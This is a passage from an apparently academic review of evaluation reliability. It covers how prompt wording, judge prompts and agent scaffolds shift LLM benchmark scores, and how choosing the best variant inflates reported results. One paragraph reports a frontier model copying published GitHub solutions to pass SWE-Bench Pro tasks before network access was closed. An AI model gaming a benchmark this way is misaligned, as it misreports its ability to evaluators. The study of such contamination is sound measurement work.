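In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer models by collecting 20 answers to each question with about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of it and 20 without. Two batches of 20 answers would differ somewhat by chance, so they estimated that noise from the answers without the nonsense words and subtracted it. GPT-5.5's average score moved by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

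Accuracy on individual questions changed more than the averages did. On MMLU-Pro, adding the nonsense changed GPT-5.4's chance of answering a question correctly by an average of 4.6 points, up or down. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, its chance fell by 26 points. The questions affected in one model were unrelated to those affected in another. A few averages did shift, sometimes upwards. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA with the nonsense in front.

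These two kinds of sensitivity affect a prompt search differently. A shift in the average is a real difference between variants, which the search can find and keep. When individual answers change but the average stays the same, there is no real improvement to find, but one prompt can still score higher by luck. Two prompts that get different questions right will usually have different scores on a short test, even if their true scores are the same. If they got exactly the same questions right, their scores would always be equal, and choosing the higher one could not inflate the reported score. The number of changed answers also determines how strongly the variants' errors are correlated, which is calculated in a later section.

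### How stable the best prompt is

If real differences between prompts are small, the top-scoring prompt should change from one sample of questions to the next. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks and ran three small open models on random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions, five of each size.

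The overall order of the prompts was often fairly stable across subsets of questions. For Phi-3-mini on 200-question subsets of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the rank correlation between two subsets averaged 0.91, but the same prompt came first in both subsets for only two of the ten pairs. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, a different prompt won on each of five 200-question subsets. Du and colleagues explain that the bad prompts can be identified from any subset, while the good ones score too close together to separate. The bad prompts therefore increase the measured spread but do little to reduce the winner's luck.

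They also tried a more cautious rule, which penalises prompts whose scores vary a lot between subsets. With 50 GSM8K questions, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's chosen prompt on a left-out subset from 22.8% to 31.2%. That average comes from only five subsets, whose results varied by more than 12 points. In some MMLU settings, the rule chose slightly worse prompts.

The low accuracies in the ranking experiment are another reason for doubt, because Faghih and colleagues measured 91% on GSM8K for a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. A gap that large suggests that the grader failed to read many correct answers or that they were cut off, so the experiment's GSM8K results may partly reflect which prompts suited the grader.

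### Prompts for AI judges

Replacing rigid rules with an AI judge adds a second prompt, which tells the judge how to grade. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five judge models, each with five wordings of the same grading instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with an unchanged prompt and almost no randomness, and 0.80 among human graders who received the different wordings. Changing the wording reduced the AI judges' agreement to 0.40 according to the average in the paper's main table, or to 0.24 according to its text.

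Randomness in the judge's output can have a similar effect. Agreement was only 0.39 when the wording was fixed but the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was raised to 0.7. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judges, asked at temperature 1 which of two replies was better, changed about 14% of their verdicts when asked again under the same conditions.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compares eight versions of the judge's instructions on 496 test prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Total scores could stay close together, but only 162 test prompts kept the same outcome under all eight versions. The experiment also included an unchanged rerun to show how much outcomes vary by chance. The new instructions changed more outcomes than the rerun did, whether the original verdict had been narrow or clear, so the wording had an effect beyond noise.

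Rewording a judge's prompt can also change how it ranks models. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under five wordings, using 100 samples per task. When the judge checked factual answers, models changed places in 43% of the comparisons between wordings. On one set of dialogues, the order never changed. With so few samples, a few changed verdicts could be enough to swap closely matched models.

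An evaluator who tries several judge prompts and keeps the one that gives the highest score is also taking a maximum, even if the tested model's prompt never changes. Part of the gain may be luck. The rest may come from wording that makes the judge more lenient, and that part would persist on fresh tasks.

### How much of a best-of-20 lead is real

The formula for the winner's lead uses a standard deviation, *s*, so the FormatSpread gap must be converted to one. In a normal sample of 320, the highest and lowest values are on average about 5.8 standard deviations apart. LLaMA-2-70B's median gap of 17.1 points thus gives a standard deviation of about 3 points, the value used in the earlier examples. Hua and colleagues report recent standard deviations for seven models on ARC-Challenge, measured across 12 templates with an AI judge marking the answers. These range from 0.5 to 2 points, with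 a median of 0.7.

The table puts both values into the formula for 20 variants with an average true score of 60% and independent errors.

| Spread of true scores | Questions | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points (LLaMA-2-70B, 2023) | 100 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 27% |
| 3 points | 1,600 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 86% |
| 0.7 points (seven models, 2025) | 100 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 2% |
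| 0.7 points | 1,600 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 25% |

On 100 questions the two leads are similar, at 10.7 and 9.2 points. On new questions, the older model's winner keeps almost three points of its lead, while the recent model's winner keeps almost nothing. The recent models actually scored between 83% and 96% on ARC-Challenge, and the standard error is smaller at accuracies that high. Even at 90% accuracy, though, only 5% of the lead on 100 questions would be real.

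Both spreads are probably too high, because each comes from observed scores that include some luck. The conversion from the FormatSpread gap also assumes a bell curve. If a few broken formats caused most of the gap, less of the winner's lead was real.

Tasks also vary widely around the median. In a quarter of LLaMA-2-70B's tasks, the gap was at least 29 points. That corresponds to a spread of 5 points or more, which means at least half of the lead on 100 questions is real. If an evaluator had tested GPT-5.4 with both the standard LegalBench prompt and the simpler one on those contract clauses, nearly all of the simpler prompt's lead would have been real.

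## How far scaffolds move scores

Rewording a prompt usually moves a recent model's average score by a few points at most. Changing the scaffold can move it much more. Published estimates of the score difference between two scaffolds with the same model range from less than one point to 48 points.

### What an evaluator can change

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists six decisions built into every scaffold: what text to show the model, how it calls tools, how to parse its replies, when to retry, how to summarise earlier steps and when to stop. The table gives two options for each of five such decisions.

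| Part | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line only | Separate tools to read, search and edit files |
| Control loop | The model reasons and acts one step at a time | The model writes a full plan, then carries it out |
| Context | Drop the oldest results when space runs out | Summarise earlier steps |
| Errors | End the task after a malformed tool call | Report the error and let the model retry |
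| Limits | Stop any command after 30 seconds | No limit on single commands |

Two options for each part already give 32 scaffolds. Four options give 1,024, and combining those with five prompts gives 5,120 variants.

Agent runs are too expensive to test that many scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report that running Claude Opus 4.1 once on 50 programming tasks cost about $1,790 at list prices. At that price, testing 1,024 scaffolds would cost about $1.8 million. Evaluators therefore compare a handful of scaffolds, often on few tasks with one attempt at each.

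The best scaffold is also hard to guess without testing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that a scaffold's complexity does not predict its effectiveness. Raising a model's reasoning effort does not reliably help either, since it left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues.

### The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

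Much of the evidence for large effects comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public GitHub projects. Human annotators chose them from the larger SWE-bench by screening out unclear issues and unfair tests. The agent writes a patch for each issue, and the official grading program applies it and runs the project's tests. Each leaderboard entry is for one model in one scaffold, and different teams submit the entries.

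*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 of these entries. Only 61 named a single model in usable form, and the researchers sorted those by hand into 30 models and 34 scaffolds. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and scored between 33.6% and 63.4%. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the leaderboard are all within 8.8 points of each other.

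Random variation in which tasks were sampled cannot explain a 30-point gap. If nine equally good scaffolds each solved about half of 500 tasks, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about seven points by chance, or less if the scaffolds were tested on the same tasks.

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues used five cases in which a team had submitted the same scaffold with the same model more than once. The median range in those cases was 5.4 points, about a third of the range between scaffolds. These differences reflect more than chance, since teams revise their scaffolds between submissions. One team's three entries with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

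The comparison between 15.6 and 5.4 is also flawed because a range grows with the number of scores in it. Nine random draws from one distribution span on average 2.6 times as much as two. The counts in the paper imply that four of the five repeated pairs had two submissions and one had three, while three of the models appeared with six, eight and nine scaffolds. Part of the difference between the two medians therefore comes from the number of entries compared. The same counts imply that the median of 15.6 is based on at most eight models.

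The leaderboard suggests that scaffolds make less difference for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives a range of 73.2% to 77.6% for "Claude Opus 4/4.5", but the lowest of the three scores belongs to Opus 4. The scores from the two scaffolds that ran Opus 4.5 differ by only 0.8 points. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, however, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold.

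### Running the same model in two scaffolds

When one evaluator runs all the scaffolds, differences between teams no longer affect the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues did this on several benchmarks, including 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They compared SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for editing code, with a generalist scaffold they built to work across benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist scaffold |
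|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low reasoning) | 54% | 6% |
| o3 | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high reasoning) | 54% | 46% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% |

The 48-point gap for o4-mini is 24 of the 50 tasks, far too many to be chance. The eight-point gap for Claude Opus 4.1 is only four tasks and could easily be chance, since most of these results come from single runs. A model that solves 23 tasks in one scaffold and none in another is probably incompatible with the second in some basic way. Like the unreadable answer formats that ruin some prompts, such a failure is weak evidence of how much scores differ between two working scaffolds.

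On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, the better scaffold depended on the model. GPT-5 scored 42.3% with SeeAct and 32.0% with Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28.3% with SeeAct and 38.3% with Browser-Use. Across the ten model configurations run with both scaffolds, the scaffolds' average scores were close, at 33.4% and 32.2%, but each configuration's two scores differed by 7.9 points on average.

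Liu and colleagues found similar reversals on the SWE-bench leaderboard. In six of the nine comparisons they could make, the gap between two scaffolds changed significantly with the model, and in some the scaffold that led on one model trailed on another. The winner of a scaffold search on one model may therefore be a poor choice for a different model.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered hypotheses before comparing three scaffolds on five models. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the middle level, with three attempts at each. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a plan and then executes it.

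On the middle level, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

The paper's headline figure for Claude Opus 4.7 is larger, at 28 points, because it leaves out runs that failed due to a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong answers gives the 14 points above. The true gap could lie between the two. The fault occurred when the model fetched web pages and mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, so leaving out the failed runs may have removed harder questions from those scaffolds' scores but not from ReAct's.

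ReAct also differed in its tools, since it had a full web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is cleaner. Gemini scored 86.0% with the plan-then-execute scaffold and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of almost 11 points. For GPT-5.5, Starace reports that the confidence interval around the six-point gap narrowly excludes zero. This is weak evidence that the scaffolds differ, because equally good scaffolds would also produce a positive gap.

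### Noise in a 15-task comparison

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes a small τ-bench comparison that uses the same 15 tasks throughout. Each cell shows how many of them a model completed.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

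The largest swing, the 0.267 mentioned earlier, is a net difference of four tasks for GPT-4o. The model completed six tasks with tool-calling that it failed with ReAct, and two with ReAct that it failed with tool-calling. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time.

The experimenters ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling a second time without changing anything, and it completed 13 tasks instead of 11. If two identical runs typically disagree on two tasks, each run's total has a random error with a standard deviation of about one task. The best and worst of four equally good scaffolds would then differ by about two tasks by chance. The reported four-task swing is the largest of three models' swings, and chance alone would make the largest of three about 2.8 tasks. Most of the reported swing could therefore be luck, though this is a rough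 estimate based on a single rerun.

The table contains some evidence of a real effect. ReAct came last for all three models, which would happen about one time in 16 if the scaffolds were equally good, ignoring ties. Across the three models, it completed 21 of 45 tasks, while tool-calling completed 31. The consistency across models is better evidence than the 0.267.

### Where scaffolds barely matter

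Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger controlled comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They first reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, discarded 89 and repaired 391 of the remaining 642. They then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks, under a locked protocol that let the agent contact only the server running the model.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
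|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run solved its task, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the remaining 65% was variation from run to run on the same task.

These percentages are shares of the variance in individual pass/fail results, which is so large that even a substantial difference between averages explains little of it. The 0.3% corresponds to scaffold averages of 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2%, a range of three points. It excludes the further 0.4% explained by some scaffolds suiting some models better than others. On Online Mind2Web, the choice of scaffold moved the typical model's score by eight points, but a similar calculation would attribute almost none of the variance to it.

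High scores also limit the differences between scaffolds, since a model at 97% has little room to improve. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a gap of 22 percentage points. But GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold, so a lack of room to improve is not the only reason its scores were stable.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found small differences in accuracy. It tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, and the success rates for one model differed by at most eight points. Only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, but 50 tasks are too few to reliably detect real differences of several points. The difference in token use was much clearer, with one scaffold using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Dan and colleagues likewise found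 that Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi.

### Why the estimates disagree

The leaderboard studies and the controlled studies measure different things. A public leaderboard entry reflects its date and the team's whole effort, including the scaffold and the hours spent adapting it to one model. Teams also choose which results to submit, so some entries may be the best of several private attempts, and some poor results may never appear. Liu and colleagues therefore call their results associations, not effects of the scaffold.

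Controlled studies remove those influences but mostly test a few general-purpose scaffolds not tuned to the model, so they can miss gains that a determined search would find. The experimenters may also repair problems that would otherwise appear as scaffold effects. Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of the SWE-Bench Pro task images until Dan and colleagues patched them. Counting the failed installations as failed tasks would have increased the reported difference between scaffolds.

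Internet access can also create apparent differences in scores. Before Dan and colleagues closed the network, one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. Kapoor and colleagues discarded every result from the official few-shot scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks after finding that its worked examples came from the test itself.

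How much the choice of scaffold matters also depends on the benchmark. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data and estimated how closely model rankings from two scaffolds would match, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and 0.15 for Online Mind2Web. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and running more tasks would not make up for that. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from near zero to 0.58.

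A scaffold can change scores without changing the ranking of models, for example by raising every model's score by 20 points. On CORE-Bench Hard, Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialised scaffold beat the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons.

How much of the best scaffold's lead is luck depends on how much the scaffolds' true scores differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's range across nine scaffolds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points, and Kimi K3's range across three corresponds to about 1 point. Suppose an evaluator tries five scaffolds on 50 tasks, with an average true score of 60% and independent errors. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner leads the average scaffold by 14 points, and almost 10 of those reflect a higher true score. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner still leads by 8 points, but only 0.2 of those reflect a higher true score.

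Scaffolds with similar average scores can still solve different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. As with prompts that get different questions right, one scaffold can therefore score highest by chance even when the true scores are equal.

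## How similar variants and repeated tuning change the bias

Most of the inflation figures so far assume that the variants' errors are independent. But evaluators usually run all their variants on the same questions, so the errors are partly shared. If the 100 questions in a test happen to be easy, every prompt's score rises equally, so the winner stays the same.

### Shared luck

Suppose the errors of any two variants have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always identical. Each error then has two parts:

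error of variant i = c + uᵢ

The shared part, c, has variance re², and the variant's own part, uᵢ, has variance (1 − r)e². Adding the same c to every score doesn't change their order, so for equally good variants the winner's error is c plus the largest of the uᵢ. Over many draws of questions, c averages zero. Only the variants' own parts contribute to the bias, and the earlier formula needs one change:

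selection inflation ≈ e√(1 − r) × k(N)

In the opening example, with 20 equally good prompts and 100 questions, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the inflation from about nine points to 4.9 × 0.447 × 1.87 = 4.1 points. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) derives upper limits on a closely related bias using the same fact, that positive correlation cancels in the score differences that decide the selection.

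Correlation between variants removes much of the bias but doesn't make the published score much more precise, because the luck the variants share remains in it. With r = 0.8, the winner's score is four points too high on average, and in about two thirds of tests the error is between zero and nine points.

When the variants really differ in quality, testing them on the same questions also helps the evaluator choose a better one. In the earlier example with a spread of 3 points, the winner led the average variant by 10.7 points, of which 2.9 were real. With r = 0.8, the lead shrinks to 6.9 points, but 4.5 are real. For recent models with a spread of 0.7 points, the real share of the lead on 100 questions rises from 2% to 9%, which is still small.

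Each run has its own randomness in the model's output. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a study of automated scaffold search, scores from repeated runs on 48 planning tasks had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. In the paper's calculation, picking the best of 10 to 30 scaffolds after one run each inflates the score by at most 5 to 6 points. That limit uses the approximation √(2 ln N). The exact values of k(N) give 3.5 to 4.7 points for equally good scaffolds with independent errors. Averaging four runs per scaffold halves these figures.

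### Changed answers

The correlation depends on how often two prompts get different questions right. If both prompts pass a question or both fail it, that question adds nothing to the difference between their scores. Let *d* be the share of questions that exactly one of the two gets right. For two equally good prompts, the difference on a single question has variance d, which must equal 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). Therefore

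1 − r = d / (2p(1 − p))

Substituting this into the inflation formula removes p:

selection inflation ≈ k(N) × √(d / 2m)

The table applies the formula to 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions. The correlations assume a true score of 60%.

| Questions on which two prompts' grades differ | Correlation of errors | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 0.94 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 4.2 |
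| 20% | 0.58 | 5.9 |
| 48% | 0 | 9.1 |

The bias is larger when prompt variants change many individual answers, even if the average score stays the same. If any two of 20 equally good prompts disagreed at the rates Faghih and colleagues found for GPT-4.1, the best score on 100 questions would be 4.9 points too high on short factual questions, where 14% of grades changed, and 2.3 points too high on school mathematics, where 3% changed. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the rates compare the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings, not one rewording with another.

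*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* found that rewriting an instruction changed roughly 3% to 20% of the grades in its experiments, so most of the table falls within the range of real searches.

Even separately built models share much of the luck that comes from which test items were chosen. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

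### The effective number of variants

The *effective number of variants* is the number of independent variants that would produce the same selection effect as the correlated ones tried. With r = 0.8, the best score among 20 equally good prompts is inflated about as much as the best among three independent ones.

Researchers also use a different measure of variety, the *participation ratio*. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how the variation among prompts divides into separate patterns:

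participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The ratio is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the variation and equals the number of prompts if all patterns are equally strong. For N prompts with the same correlation r between each pair, it is N / (1 + (N − 1)r²). The table compares the ratio with the effective number, which is interpolated between whole numbers.

| Correlation | 20 variants: effective number | 20 variants: participation ratio | 100 variants: effective number | 100 variants: participation ratio |
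|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

As an evaluator adds similar prompts, the participation ratio soon levels off, but the bias keeps growing. The ratio is also the same whether a correlation is positive or negative, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes. If one prompt does well exactly when another does badly, the ratio counts them as near-duplicates, even though picking the better of the two inflates the score more than picking the better of two independent prompts.

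### An 8.8-point bias from 100 prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint, measured the bias on real pools of prompts for three classification tasks: SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), Subj (subjective or objective sentences) and AG News (news topics). It used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The experimenters recorded which questions each prompt got right, then varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of questions from 20 to 200.

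The inflation grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of questions. It reached 8.8 points on Subj with 100 prompts and 100 questions. Yet the study reports that its pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. The participation ratio and a "moment-matching" method, which works backwards from the observed selection gap, both gave this range.

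An effective number of 3.5 and an inflation of 8.8 points contradict each other under the definition of the effective number used here. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 5 points, which occurs at 50% accuracy. The best of 3.5 independent draws would therefore be less than 5 points too high on average, and an inflation of 8.8 points would require at least 16 independent draws.

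A very low participation ratio is compatible with a large bias, which may explain part of the conflict. In a pool of 108 equally correlated prompts, a ratio of 3.5 implies a correlation of about 0.53. Choosing among 100 such prompts would inflate the best score by up to 8.6 points, close to the measured value. The moment-matching estimate is harder to reconcile. It would make sense if the study compared the gap with the whole spread of the prompts' scores, including real differences in quality, instead of with the sampling error alone.

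For errors of a given size, positive correlation between prompts reduces the bias, although the study's abstract states that correlated pools have a larger bias than independent prompts would. With 100 independent, equally good prompts at 50% accuracy, the inflation would be 12.5 points, well above the 8.8 points measured in the study. The study also found that a correction based on the full number of prompts overshoots badly, which suggests the same effect. The 8.8 points is a direct measurement that doesn't depend on either estimator, so it is better evidence than the effective numbers.

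The study found less variety among prompts written by a language model than among handwritten or paraphrased ones. The effective number of model-written prompts was 1.7% to 4.1% of the actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for each of the other two kinds. Group size could account for some or all of this difference, because the percentage tends to fall as a group grows and the model-written group was the largest. An effective number can't be below one, so a figure of 1.7% requires at least 59 model-written prompts, which leaves at most 52 for the other two groups together.

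### Writing prompts after seeing the scores

The formulas above apply when an evaluator fixes the list of variants before running any of them. In prompt tuning, the evaluator usually runs a prompt, looks at the score and perhaps the failures, then writes another prompt to do better on the same questions. Statisticians call this *adaptive* analysis.

Adaptive tuning can concentrate the luck of many attempts in one variant. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a competition leaderboard. Imagine a test of 100 yes/no questions, half of which a random guesser would get right, and a competitor who sees only the score of each submission:

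1. The competitor submits 100 sets of random answers.
2. The competitor keeps the sets that score at least 50%, about half of them.
3. For each question, the competitor submits the majority answer among the sets that remain.

The remaining sets average about 54% on these questions because the competitor kept the ones that scored well by chance. The majority vote combines their small advantages, so the final submission scores about 70%, though it would score 50% on new questions. The best of the 100 random sets would score only about 62.5%, and a list fixed in advance would need more than 10,000 sets for its best score to average 70%. The competitor made only 101 submissions, so counting submissions badly understates the extent of the search.

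Blum and Hardt prove that the bias from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. If the k submissions are fixed in advance, the largest error grows only as √(log k / n).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) state in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that if an analyst chooses the quantities to estimate in advance, the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of quantities. It can grow in direct proportion to that number when the analyst chooses the quantities adaptively and estimates each with a plain average. One round of adaptivity can be enough to cause this, as in the leaderboard attack, where only the last submission depends on earlier scores.

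The prompts an evaluator tried are only a few of those the search could have produced. After each test of n questions, the evaluator sees one of n + 1 possible scores and may write a different prompt in response to each. As Mania and colleagues note, k rounds can therefore lead to as many as (n + 1)^(k − 1) different final choices. For 20 rounds on 100 questions, that is 101¹⁹. Substituting this number for N in the upper bound e√(2 ln N) gives about 65 points, which is useless because a true score of 60% can't be overstated by more than 40 points. An evaluator who also reads individual failures gets even more information than the score provides.

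*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation that produced a large bias from pure noise. The training and test sets each had 10,000 examples, and every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. A simulated analyst built a classifier from 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. The classifier scored over 63% on the reused test set, although no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

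Both groups proved that limiting what the analyst learns can control the problem. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout compares a candidate's score on the training set with its score on a protected set. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the protected score plus random noise and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. The number of accurate answers can be exponential in the size of the protected set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit the training set too often. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. For k submissions and a protected set of size n, its largest error scales as (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the competitor uses.

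### How much reuse costs in practice

These proofs concern the worst an analyst could do, deliberately or not, and ordinary competitors usually overfit much less. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and found little overfitting. They suggest that competitors who use a leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Dwork and colleagues, however, write that Kaggle's final evaluations on unused data frequently reveal significant overfitting.

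Nearly a decade of reusing ImageNet's test set also caused little visible overfitting. When researchers collected new test images, accuracy fell, but the newer models, which scored higher on the old test, also scored higher on the new one. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity of the models. Under a standard guarantee, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence for all of them together, if researchers choose the models in advance. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case bias is also smaller when each question has many possible answers instead of two.

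Evidence on whether repeated prompt tuning adds bias is mixed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* includes real runs of EvoPromptGA, which breeds new prompts from the best existing ones. On all three tasks, the measured bias fell within the 90% prediction band obtained by drawing the same numbers of prompts and questions from stored results without adaptive search. In these runs, adaptive search added no detectable bias beyond that expected from the number of prompts.

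### Loops that reuse one small set

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* has the most detailed measurements of repeated tuning. The researchers wrote down the hypotheses and tests for its main experiment in advance. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on the selection set. The benchmarks included TREC, where the model classifies questions by the kind of answer they need, and Banking77, where it classifies bank customers' messages. The examples of failures came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The "excess" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

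| Model and benchmark | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The earlier ranges of 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256 come from these runs. On Banking77, the reported gain from the loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell slightly.

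The inflation grew over the rounds. With 16 questions, and after subtracting the luck in the starting instruction's score, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that. These averages are far below the theoretical worst case. A single pick of the top scorer among 80 equally good rewrites would inflate the score by about 7 to 19 points if the rewrites disagreed on 3% to 20% of questions.

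Replacing an already selected instruction added less bias than a fresh comparison would have. With 16 questions, such replacements overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 predicted for a fresh set. One possible reason, which the paper calls "lock-in", is that when the current instruction's score was lucky, a rewrite has to be very good or very lucky to replace it. The experiments didn't isolate this cause. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* reruns each accepted scaffold before the next round, so that a lucky score doesn't become the new baseline.

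The same study of self-improvement loops tested two published prompt optimizers, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, writing the instructions. In GEPA, the larger model revises the instructions based on failures, and the optimizer returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Both use the validation set as a selection set. The table compares the gain over the starting instruction on the selection set with the gain on held-out questions, averaged over five runs.

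| Optimizer and benchmark | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

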